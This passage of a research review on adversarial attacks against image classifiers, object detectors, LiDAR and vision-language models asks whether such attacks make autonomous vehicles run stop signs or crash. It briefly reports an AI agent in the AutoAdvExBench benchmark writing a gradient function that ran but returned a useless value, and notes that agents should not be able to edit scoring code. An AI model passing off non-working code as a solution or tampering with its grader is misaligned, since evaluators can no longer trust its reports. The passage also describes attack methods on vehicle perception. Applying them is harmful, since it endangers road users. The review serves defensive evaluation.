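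BPDA doesn't help much here either, because it often assumes a step returns the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this is nearly true of JPEG compression and blurring, but a diffusion model substantially changes even a clean image.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) removed the randomness from the attacker's problem and found that diffusion-based purification models had little ability to clean away the attack. Their protection had come mainly from the randomness, which made it hard for the attacker to find a good direction in which to change the input.

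In 2025, Kassis and colleagues published DiffBreak, an attack designed for these defences. When *TARO* (2026) ran it on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of two standard purifiers to 0.0%. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table above, because the attack makes smooth, large-scale changes and limits them by a perceptual measure instead of a maximum change per pixel. But the different budget doesn't fully explain the result. Talluri's summary of DiffBreak reports that the defence also collapsed once Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly, even in versions that took a majority vote over several runs.

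*TARO* presents a newer purifier and reports that it holds up much better against DiffBreak. But Kassis and colleagues designed DiffBreak to break older purifiers, so this test may repeat the mistake that Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020. An attack built for the new purifier would be a better test.

### The worst of many kinds of attack

A fixed set can also be too narrow. AutoAttack limits how much the pixel values may change, but an attacker might rotate the image or shift its colours. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against 180 attacks, made up of nine types at 20 strengths each. The defences had made progress on average, but all 16 did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

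That result depends on how strong the strongest settings are, so a tester using this approach should check that people can still recognise the images. The gap between average and worst case matters even with a narrower choice of attacks. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points for leading CIFAR-10 models across several ways of measuring the change to an image. The worst case should include only attacks that the threat model allows. For example, if the attacker can only put a sticker on a bus, it should not include failures caused by rotating the whole image.

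### Letting the framework search for the attack

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, took up the possibility that Tramèr and colleagues had dismissed. They observed that adaptive attacks consist largely of reusable parts, so they built a search space from these parts and used a program to search it for a good combination against each defence. In tests on 24 defences, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for 10 models, and its attacks on the rest were about as strong or slightly stronger.

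A framework that can already swap losses and search methods has most of what it needs to try many combinations on a few images and run the best ones on the full test set. Running the 576 combinations from Sheatsley and colleagues for 40 steps on each of 50 images would take about 1.15 million gradients, fewer than the 1.9 million AutoAttack can take on 1,000 images if the model withstands every attack. Trying many combinations doesn't create false alarms, because the framework checks every input on the model itself. If the model uses randomness, the check needs fresh random draws, so that a lucky draw during the search doesn't count as a success.

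*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's manual selection of attacks with an automatic one, but builds its candidates from the same attacks. This may give a better set for the same effort, but it can't introduce an attack idea that those attacks lack.

AUTO-ART, a framework by the independent researcher Talluri, offers more than 50 attacks and chooses among them partly based on earlier results. It first computes a score called RDI, which measures how well a network's internal values separate the classes and takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to run attacks. Talluri reports that RDI's rankings of models agree with AutoAttack's to a Kendall's τ of at least 0.81, meaning that at least nine pairs of models in ten come out in the same order. RDI could help a tester decide which models to attack first, but the evidence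 for it comes only from convolutional classifiers, and it doesn't produce an adversarial example.

All these searches are limited by the parts people have supplied. If a defence shuffles the image in an unusual way before it reaches the network, a person reading the code would notice, but a program that mixes known losses and optimisers may never detect this.

### AI agents that read the defence's code

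An AI agent can also read a defence's code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences of image classifiers. The agent receives the defence's code, a working version of the model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. The attack is scored without human judgement by measuring the model's accuracy on the altered images. It succeeds if that accuracy is less than half the model's accuracy on the original images.

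The benchmark has 51 real implementations and 24 simpler ones from a self-study course. To find the real ones, the team started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 with suitable public code. They could run the code from only 46 of these, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

The agent first had to get predictions from the defence in a standard form, then make the calculation differentiable, try a single gradient step, and extend this to PGD. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best model on the real code in the first version of the paper, completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

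The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Several agents together broke 87% and 37%, respectively. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code, because Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 were almost equal on the exercises but not on the real defences.

Sonnet 3.7 failed to get usable predictions from 20 of the 51 defences and failed to get a gradient from another nine. An engineer who has connected a model to a framework has already done much of the work of getting both. Sonnet 3.7 broke half of the remaining 22 defences, though these may have been the easier ones.

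Agents also need checking. In one case, the agent couldn't differentiate a step in the defence, so it wrote a gradient function that returned the sum of the input pixels. The code ran, but the gradient was useless. A framework that compares each gradient with small measured changes in the loss would have caught this.

These results show what agents could do in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stop at Sonnet 3.7. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) is more recent, but its main gradient test is the single-step fast gradient sign method, so it doesn't test adaptive attacks. In attacks on language models, however, *Claudini* (2026) found that agents given a library of existing attacks, their past results and a scoring script devised algorithms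 that beat all 30 or more existing methods. A reusable framework provides the same three things for perception models.

Planning a security test around the 37% figure would therefore be a mistake. Attackers can also use current agents, which are cheap. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, even the most expensive model cost $3.74 per defence, or about $280 for all 75.

### Detectors and LiDAR

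Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. For segmentation, the closest equivalent to AutoAttack is the set of three attacks described earlier, which use different losses. The attack sets by Winter and colleagues for object detectors and by Gkillas and colleagues for LiDAR have not been tested on dozens of published defences, as AutoAttack has.

AutoAttack doesn't carry over easily to pedestrian detectors. APGD can work with a detector's loss, but the DLR loss needs at least three class scores and its targeted form needs four, so neither suits a detector that looks only for pedestrians. FAB searches for the boundary between two labels of one image, but a single pedestrian may have many candidate boxes, each with its own boundary. The rule for combining attacks also needs to change, because mean average precision isn't an average over images, so the framework can't take the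 lowest value for each one. For each image, it could keep the attack that hides the most pedestrians, then compute the usual scores.

Testing with a fixed attack can easily make a LiDAR defence seem stronger than it is. Suppose a filter deletes any point with fewer than five others within 20 centimetres. An attack that scatters 300 false points around a car loses most of them, and the detector looks robust. An attacker who knows the rule places the points in 50 tight clusters of six, and the filter keeps them all. The attacker can use the same search method and loss, and changes only where the points may go.

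### What to leave open to the tester

The fixed set should run first on every model, since it catches most weak defences with little effort. After that, a person or an agent needs to be able to change the parts of the attack that a particular defence might affect. These include the loss, the layers the attack can read, the substitute for any step that lacks a useful gradient, and the kinds of change allowed. Each can have a default, so that an engineer connecting a model doesn't have to think about all of them.

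The framework should also accept altered images or scans made outside it by any method. *AutoAdvExBench* works this way. The scoring code would check that each input stays within the threat model, run the target on it and keep the result if it is the target's worst so far. A specialist could then write an attack that fits none of the framework's categories and still get a comparable score. If the specialist is an AI agent, the scoring code should run where the agent can't edit it.

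The framework should report two figures, as RobustBench does, one from the fixed set and one from the best attack so far. The first allows a fair comparison between models, and the second better reflects the actual risk. The tester should note in the run record how long they studied the defence and which ideas failed, because an unchanged second figure is weak evidence of robustness if nobody tried hard to lower it.

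Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to measuring a model on test data, which developers should do only when the design is finished. If the developers change the defence after seeing the result, they can rerun the fixed set of attacks overnight, but the tester has to start the adaptive attack again because it was built for the previous version.

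## What has testing many architectures with one procedure shown?

Several studies have run the same attacks on many models to find out whether some detector architectures are safer for vehicles than others. All found serious weaknesses, but their results differ on which designs are safest, and two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same LiDAR detector.

### Transfer between camera detectors

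Most camera detectors begin with a backbone, a large network that turns the image into features for the rest of the detector. Convolutional backbones such as ResNet-50 combine values from small neighbourhoods of the image. Transformer backbones such as the Swin family learn which parts of the image to combine. DETR uses both methods, with a transformer after a ResNet-50 backbone.

Winter and colleagues ran four attacks on seven detectors, all trained on the COCO photographs and tested on PASCAL VOC. They made the altered images using two or three source models, then tested all seven detectors on them. One attack, OSFD, distorts the features inside the source model, while CAA and EBAD are designed mainly to change labels. The table gives the share of clean mAP each detector lost. EBAD and CAA ran with ε at 30, and the EBAD column is for the version aimed at YOLOv3.

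| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | CAA | EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8% | 91.3% | 70.4% | 67.3% | 92.1% | 74.5% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% | 41.2% | 39.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 90.7% | 95.7% | 89.8% | 95.7% | 72.5% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 54.7% | 53.9% |
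| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9% | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4% | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% | 3.8% | 4.5% |

The fourth attack, PhantomSponges, lowered DINO's mAP by 2.3% and that of the other models by between 10.9% and 19.1%. The study also scores localisation and labelling separately, but Mask R-CNN and FCOS have identical scores under every attack. This is probably a copying error, so mAP is the safer measure.

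OSFD reduced the mAP of every detector except DINO by at least 67%, whichever model the adversarial images were made on. Winter and colleagues go too far in concluding that current attacks fail to transfer to transformer-based detectors like DINO, a modern descendant of DETR. DETR also has a transformer, and it lost about as much mAP to OSFD as the convolutional detectors did. Mask R-CNN has a Swin transformer backbone, and images made on the convolutional YOLOv3 still reduced its mAP by 85.5%. Even DINO's loss of 40.2% is substantial.

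The backbone seems to affect how well an attack transfers more than the rest of the detector does. OSFD images made on Faster R-CNN reduced the performance of each of the three detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone by more than 93%, and that of any other detector by at most 78%. DINO's performance fell most when the source was Mask R-CNN, the only source with a backbone from the same Swin family. A tester who has to rely on transfer should therefore look for a surrogate with the target's backbone.

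DINO was also never used as a source model for generating attacks, so the study didn't test direct attacks on it. Its results show that attacks made on other models transfer poorly to it, but they don't establish that it is robust. On the adversarial images made using Faster R-CNN, DINO's mAP was 75.8%, the same as YOLOv3's on clean images. DINO also has the largest Swin backbone and the highest clean accuracy of the seven, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of its architecture.

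Retraining a model can change its score a great deal, even when its architecture stays the same. When Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on ordinary VOC photographs, with no attacked images, its mAP under EBAD at an ε of 10 rose from 22.0% to 48.7%. They think the extra training helped because it brought the model closer to the test data. Another possibility is that the attacked images were made for the old weights and were less effective against the new ones.

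### Direct attacks on many models

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, provides some of the missing evidence on DINO. It tests 61 object detectors and 76 segmentation models with 20-step white-box attacks. DINO was among the few detectors that stood out for keeping their accuracy under these attacks, but only with a large backbone such as Swin-L. This is consistent with the transfer results. DINO's resistance probably comes more from its backbone than from the transformer that follows it.

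Across all the detectors, transformer backbones had only a slight advantage under attack, but a clearer one against blur, noise, weather and similar disturbances. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy under attack poorly, and the number of parameters predicted it only moderately.

The detector half of the benchmark uses PGD and a close variant because they run on every architecture without changes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detectors, but argues that this matters little because the aim is to compare models. This holds only if the attacks are about equally weak on every model. If PGD causes nearly all the possible damage on one detector but only half of it on another, the comparison will overstate the second detector's robustness.

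For segmentation, attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the usual limit, made almost every model fail completely, so the models couldn't be ranked. When the limit instead applied to the overall Euclidean size of the change, the models' results differed, and models that were more accurate on clean images tended to do better under attack. Here too, larger models weren't always more robust. Mask2Former has far fewer parameters than InternImage but withstood the attacks better.

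Patch attacks have produced similar results. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tested one black-box method on three detectors. By the paper's strict measure, the method suppressed detection in 89.7% of cases on Faster R-CNN, 77.5% on YOLOv5 and 59.1% on the transformer-based YOLOS. YOLOS resisted the attack best, but the paper tested only one model of each kind, so the difference could easily come from something about YOLOS other than its transformer architecture.

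Patches also transfer unevenly. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports that patches transferred between YOLO versions and in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made for convolutional detectors fooled transformer classifiers, but it leaves comparison with ordinary patches and random noise to future work, so some of the errors may have come from covering part of the picture.

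Patches not designed for detectors reduce accuracy much less. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), such patches lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN and four YOLO versions by 3.0 to 4.4 points, or 8% to 9% of each model's clean score. Adding natural noise raised the loss to between 33% and 57%. The comparison doesn't report results for noise alone, so the patches' share of that larger loss is unknown. Because a weak attack will make most models look alike, the similar losses from patches alone are weak evidence that the five detectors are equally robust.

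### Pillars and voxels

Gkillas and colleagues compared PointPillars, which sorts LiDAR points into vertical columns (pillars), with SECOND, which uses small boxes (voxels). They used real scans from KITTI and simulated ones from CARLA. The table gives the share of clean mAP that each detector lost.

| Attack | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, KITTI | PointPillars, CARLA | SECOND, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
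| Move points by up to 10 cm | 89.4% | 34.5% | 96.5% | 26.8% |
| Remove 1.5% of points | 42.6% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| Inject 300 points (0.5 m limit) | 24.2% | 34.7% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

Moving the points hurt PointPillars far more than SECOND. Even with a limit of 5 centimetres, PointPillars lost 67% of its mAP on KITTI, while SECOND lost only 9%. Gkillas and colleagues suggest that voxel detectors such as SECOND are less sensitive to small movements than pillar detectors such as PointPillars. Injecting points hurt SECOND more than PointPillars on both datasets.

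Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested two detectors of each type and came to nearly the reverse conclusion. These are the shares of average precision that the detectors lost for cars on the nuScenes driving data:

| Detector | Grid | Points moved | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
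| CenterPoint | Voxels | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| PointPillars | Pillars | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% |

PointPillars is in both studies. When the attack moved points in its input, it lost 89.4% in one and 10.0% in the other. When the attack injected points, it lost 24.2% in one and 85.4% in the other.

The two experiments differ in many ways. Gkillas and colleagues used PGD on the detection loss, while Chandorkar and colleagues used an attack that learns to lower the detector's confidence. The studies also used different datasets and voxel detectors, and one averages its results over classes while the other reports results for cars. Chandorkar and colleagues had to train PointPillars for nuScenes themselves. It reached a clean mAP of only 35.9%, compared with 58.0% for CenterPoint, and they say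 their training settings may not have been the best.

Both teams offer a plausible explanation for their results. Chandorkar and colleagues argue that pillar detectors are insensitive to small shifts because they summarise each column from top to bottom, and that voxel detectors depend too much on fine local detail. But each team's explanation is contradicted by the other's table, and neither team tested its explanation by changing only the detector's grid.

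The choice of attacks also affects which detectors appear more robust. To make the test fair, Chandorkar and colleagues tested each detector with at least one attack they expected to work against it. They expected injection to work against pillar detectors and movement to work against voxel detectors, and both did. Their conclusion that pillar detectors are generally more robust therefore depends on how many attacks of each type the set includes. Judged by the worst of the three attacks in the table, PillarNeSt is the most robust detector and PointPillars the least, though both use pillars.

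They also tried LiDAttack, a black-box attack that places a few false points near an object. It usually reduced the detectors' performance by less than 2.6%, and they concluded that the models are robust to black-box attacks. When Gkillas and colleagues used a version of the same attack on SECOND, mAP fell by about a quarter, from 70.4% to 52.5%. A weak result from one black-box attack can't support such a general conclusion, particularly when another team found a version of that attack much more effective.

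Chandorkar and colleagues also found that when points were moved, FocalFormer3D lost 38.9% for cars but 81.5% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Moving points worked about as well on objects within 20 metres as on distant ones, so the larger number of points on a nearby object gave little protection. A denser sensor did not help either. CenterPoint lost 91.0% for cars on the Waymo data, which comes from a LiDAR with twice as many beams as the one in nuScenes.

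LiDAR segmentation networks have had less testing. Gkillas and colleagues ran PGD on LENet, CENet and FIDNet with the same Euclidean budget, and each network kept 72% to 73% of its clean mean IoU. All three work on flattened scans, so their similar results are weak evidence about other designs. The similarity may also be due to the choice of attack, since Square Attack later did far more damage to LENet than PGD had.

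### Detectors and vision-language models

Liang and colleagues attacked each of their eleven models directly, with a separate patch for each. The first pair of columns below covers 331 images from the collections they used to train the patches. The second pair covers Waymo street scenes, which they did not use in training. "Failed" is the conditional success rate, and "no box" is the part of that rate in which the model returned no box.

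| Model | Type | Failed | No box | Failed, Waymo | No box, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Closed-set | 78.3% | 72.8% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| YOLO26s | Closed-set | 65.3% | 62.2% | 38.7% | 31.0% |
| RT-DETRv2 | Closed-set | 61.9% | 53.5% | 80.4% | 61.2% |
| YOLO-World | Open-vocabulary | 18.2% | 15.6% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Open-vocabulary | 63.6% | 49.4% | 62.1% | 8.8% |
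| Grounding DINO Base | Open-vocabulary | 54.9% | 29.9% | 40.2% | 1.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language, box token | 57.7% | 56.7% | 35.4% | 4.6% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language, box token | 55.2% | 53.4% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language, plain text | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 0.0% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language, plain text | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language, plain text | 9.2% | 0.7% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

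On the first set of images, detectors failed between 18.2% and 78.3% of the time and vision-language models between 9.2% and 57.7%. Because these ranges overlap so much, Liang and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mostly on the individual model, not its family. The transformer-based RT-DETRv2 did about as badly as the YOLO models. The low failure rates of the plain-text models remain doubtful because these models have no box-opening token for the attack to suppress.

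On familiar images, a model's output format predicted well how it would fail. Models that open a box with a special token nearly always failed by returning no box, while models that write coordinates as text nearly always failed by returning a box in the wrong place. On Waymo, this pattern held for the models that write coordinates as text but not for those that use a special token. Missing boxes made up 98% of InternVL3-2B's failures on the familiar images but only 13% on Waymo. The closed-set detectors still failed mainly by returning no box.

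The ranking changed too. RT-DETRv2 was slightly less vulnerable than YOLO26s on the first set but more than twice as vulnerable on Waymo. PaliGemma 2-3B's vulnerability fell from 55.2% to 15.4%, while Qwen3-VL-2B's nearly doubled. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, since each model's Waymo result covers different images.

The confidence threshold alone can also change how the detectors rank. At a threshold of 0.1, the patch made Grounding DINO Tiny fail only 4.5% of the time, which would make it the most robust of the eleven detectors. At 0.4, it failed 81.2% of the time, more than YOLO11s at its usual setting. A lower threshold also produces more false detections, which this score doesn't count.

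For vision-language models, the wording of the request has a comparable effect. Liang and colleagues kept each patch fixed and tried three paraphrases of the request they had trained it on. InternVL3-2B's failure rate fell from 57.7% to between 28.0% and 45.9%, and LFM2.5-VL-3B's fell from 14.3% to about 2%. Qwen3-VL-2B's hardly changed. MiniCPM-V 4.6 became more vulnerable under all three paraphrases, and its highest failure rate exceeded PaliGemma 2-3B's lowest. An attacker who didn't know the request could train the patch on many wordings at once, as expectation over transformation does with camera views, but these tests don't show how well that would work.

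### Adding a second sensor

An attacker can disrupt a model that combines a camera with radar by changing only the camera image. Zhou (2026) tested five such algorithms in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* and found that even moderate changes to the image severely damaged both object detection and depth estimation.

The systems were much more sensitive to attacks on the camera than to attacks on the radar. According to Zhou, this is because the fusion algorithms rely heavily on the camera's dense features, while they filter the sparse radar points and weight them by confidence. An attacker can therefore ignore the radar. A fusion algorithm that relied less on the camera might do better, so the result doesn't rule out fusion as a defence.

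### Which claims about architecture hold up?

There is reasonable evidence that attacks transfer better between models that share a backbone, though it comes mainly from one attack in one study. Testers can easily apply this in a framework that already has many models connected, by choosing a surrogate with the same backbone as the target.

The evidence that transformers are safer is weaker. The large benchmark found a slight advantage and YOLOS did better than two convolutional detectors, but DETR and RT-DETRv2 had no clear advantage. DINO's good results depend on a large backbone. Winter and colleagues never used DINO as a source model, and the large benchmark attacked it only with general-purpose methods. An obvious next test would be to attack DINO with OSFD examples made on DINO itself. Running OSFD on versions with Swin-L and ResNet-50 backbones would also help show how much of the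 resistance comes from the backbone.

The claims about pillars and voxels don't hold when the attack and dataset change. The two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether PointPillars or a voxel detector is more robust to small movements of the points. An engineer choosing between them would do better to run several attacks on the candidate models, trained on the vehicle's own data.

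## Does fooling the perception model change what the vehicle or robot does?

A pedestrian is in danger only if the vehicle does the wrong thing, and none of the scores described so far measure what the vehicle does. Several more steps lie between the detector and the brakes, and each may correct a missed detection, be unaffected by it or make it worse.

### From a missed box to the brakes

Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign, and its detector misses the sign in one camera frame. The tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object. If it was already following the sign, it predicts where the sign should be now and keeps tracking it. Fusion combines the camera's results with other sources, such as LiDAR or a detailed map. If the map lists the stop sign, the miss may have no effect. The planner compares the distance to the sign with the distance the car needs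 to stop, and the controller applies the brakes.

The tracker's settings determine how many missed detections it takes to lose the sign. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated driving system that processes 20 frames per second. Its tracker starts following a sign after 4 detections in a row and drops it after 40 misses in a row, or two seconds.

If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance that it hides the sign in all of the next 40 frames is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. The chance of 4 detections in a row within those 40 frames, for a tracker that hasn't started following the sign, is only 0.3%. The attack therefore rarely makes the tracker drop a sign it is already following, but almost always prevents it from starting to follow a new one.

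Real misses aren't independent, and their order matters. Two attacks can both succeed on 90% of 60 frames but produce different runs of misses. An attack that fails on every tenth frame never produces more than nine misses in a row, while one that fails only on the first six frames produces 54 in a row, and the tracker drops the sign.

For the car not to brake at all, the tracker has to drop the sign before the car reaches its braking point. The attack must therefore start working at a distance of at least

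$$D = \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{vR}{F}$$

where v is the speed, a is the deceleration, R is the number of misses needed and F is the number of frames per second. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far the car travels during the misses. The simulated system brakes at 3.4 m/s², which gives these distances:

| Speed | Braking distance | Distance covered in 40 frames | Attack must work from |
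|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.9 m | 8.9 m | 11.9 m |
| 15 mph | 6.6 m | 13.4 m | 20.0 m |
| 25 mph | 18.4 m | 22.4 m | 40.7 m |
| 30 mph | 26.4 m | 26.8 m | 53.3 m |

### Stop signs in a simulator

Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in self-driving vehicles. Only about a quarter of the attacks and defences came with a test of the whole vehicle's behaviour, and for camera detectors the share was 7.4%. By contrast, an earlier survey found such tests in every attack paper on drone security.

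To make these tests easier, they built a platform called PASS. They tried three attacks that hide stop signs, each in 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. The sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues and another called SIB never made the car run the sign. The third, ShapeShifter, did so only at 10 mph. At higher speeds, it hid the sign in almost every frame within 10 metres, but in only about 60% to 70% of frames within 30 metres. That fits the table above, since a patch that works only at close range can succeed only against a slow car. In most of the faster runs, ShapeShifter also hid the sign for 50 frames in a row, so the tracker should eventually have dropped the sign, but presumably only after the car had stopped.

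Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five combinations of attack and detector. They printed the adversarial stop signs, filmed them along a normal driving path from 45 metres to 4 metres away, and measured how often each detector found the sign in nine distance ranges. They then ran a driving system in a simulator and randomly dropped its stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, no attack made the car run the sign in any setting where it stopped for an ordinary one.

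The most successful attack hid the sign from YOLOv2 71.2% of the time, but this was less than five percentage points above the miss rate for an ordinary sign. YOLOv2 couldn't detect an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, and averaging the study's figures over the same nine ranges gives a miss rate of 66.4%.

The random dropping may also make the attacks look weaker than they are, because it breaks up the long runs of misses that real video tends to produce. Shen and colleagues couldn't reproduce SIB, so they simulated it in the same way.

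The results also depend on the brakes and the tracker. At 35 mph, one of the original attacks never succeeded when the car could brake at 6 m/s². With braking at 3.4 m/s², the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with tracker settings from Apollo, Baidu's open driving system, and in 50% with settings from Autoware, another open system. Apollo's settings drop an object after six misses and Autoware's after five, rather than 40. However, the comparison did not include runs with an ordinary sign. The detector found an ordinary sign in only about a quarter of frames at the braking distance of 36 metres, so some of these violations may have had nothing to do with the attack.

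### Commercial cars

The early study *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from major brands.

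One study reproduced three attacks that hide stop signs or speed limit signs, generating each one using two surrogate detectors. It tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, with three drives each. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the papers that introduced the attacks when transferring them to other models.

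An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have. The test therefore covers more than the detector, but it doesn't show whether a car would have failed to brake. Three drives are also very few, since even an attack that works 63% of the time would fail on all three about 5% of the time. For safety, the cars drove at only 5 mph, so they had about five times as long to detect each sign as they would at 25 mph. The attacks might work better at normal speeds.

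Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

They also found that three of the four cars store detected signs by location. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. The car treated the sign as present until it had passed that spot. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work during the whole approach, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once.

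To estimate the effect of this memory, they divided the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If f is the attack's success rate in segment j, the estimates are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With five segments and a 50% success rate in each, a hiding attack would succeed 3% of the time and a creating attack 97%. In printed tests of SIB with full knowledge of the detector, the hiding version succeeded in 87.1% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate against a car with memory was 45.1%. The estimate for SIB's false signs was 87.6%. A framework can calculate these estimates from ordinary detector tests, without a car or a simulator.

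The formula multiplies the segments' success rates as if the segments were independent. Suppose an attack works throughout half of all approaches, perhaps those in good light, and fails throughout the rest. Its success rate is 50% in every segment and its true overall success rate is also 50%, but the formula gives 3%.

Sign memory also doesn't explain the results on the four cars very well. The attacks fooled only one car, which has this memory, and all six attacks on the one car without it failed. Poor transfer from the surrogate models to the cars' own detectors is at least as likely a reason for most of the failed attacks.

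### Attacks designed for the whole system

These studies mostly tested attacks designed with only the detector in mind. Wang and colleagues (2023) reported no violations from such attacks, but got very different results in the same paper after making two changes to them.

The first change was to train the attack on each sign size in proportion to how often it appears in the camera's frames, whereas earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally. A sign of width L at distance D appears fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is therefore proportional to 1/s², so a width of 30 pixels is 16 times as common as one of 120. The second change was to train only on distances between the farthest point of detection and the braking distance, because hiding the sign achieves nothing once the car is too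 close to stop in time.

With both changes, together called SysAdv, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. With YOLOv5 at 35 mph, it ran the sign every time, although the attack's overall success rate against the detector was only 62.3%. The original attack on YOLOv2 had a higher success rate, 71.2%, but caused no violations. A framework that already uses expectation over transformation could adopt both changes by changing only the sizes it samples.

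Their tests with pedestrians also show that the lack of violations doesn't apply to every object. A shirt pattern from an earlier paper led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs without SysAdv and 82% with it. They applied the patterns digitally. They also give no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of the collisions the pattern caused.

#### A confident box in the wrong place

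An attacker can also use the tracker's memory against the car. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, considered a tracker that runs at 30 frames per second and drops an object after 60 misses in a row. They calculated that an attack that only hides the object needs a success rate above 98%. At that rate, the attack causes 60 misses in a row even if its failures are evenly spaced, so a lower rate could be enough if the failures are clustered.

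Their own attack removes the correct box and creates another slightly to one side. The new box overlaps the tracker's prediction enough for the tracker to match it to the same object. The tracker then estimates that the object is moving sideways, so its next prediction is farther off. When the attack stops and the correct box returns, it no longer matches the prediction. The tracker treats the real object as new and ignores it for six frames, and it may keep following the false path for 60 frames.

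On 20 clips of real driving, the attack needed two or three frames on average. With three frames it succeeded almost every time, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the object. A parked car could seem to pull out in front of the vehicle for two seconds, long enough to cause an emergency stop. Making the car ahead seem to leave the lane is less clearly dangerous, because the real car is missing for only 0.2 seconds. Jia and colleagues edited recorded video and counted the attack as successful when the tracker lost the real object, so they didn't measure whether a vehicle would brake or crash.

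A tester who counts only missing boxes, and not displaced ones, may rank this attack as harmless.

#### Fooling two sensors at once

Fusing camera and LiDAR data helps only if at least one sensor is right. A sticker changes the camera image but hardly affects LiDAR. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) therefore changed the shape of objects such as traffic cones, which affects both sensors. They rendered each shape as a camera image and a LiDAR scan. The step that groups LiDAR points into cells blocks gradients, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation.

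In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. This is stronger evidence than the pedestrian test because the car could avoid the normal cone. Cao and colleagues also 3D-printed an altered object, and a real LiDAR failed to detect it in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene, both sensors failed to detect the object at 85% to 90% of positions. The attacker needed full knowledge of the fusion system, and the collisions happened only in simulation, but the results show that adding a second sensor isn't a complete defence.

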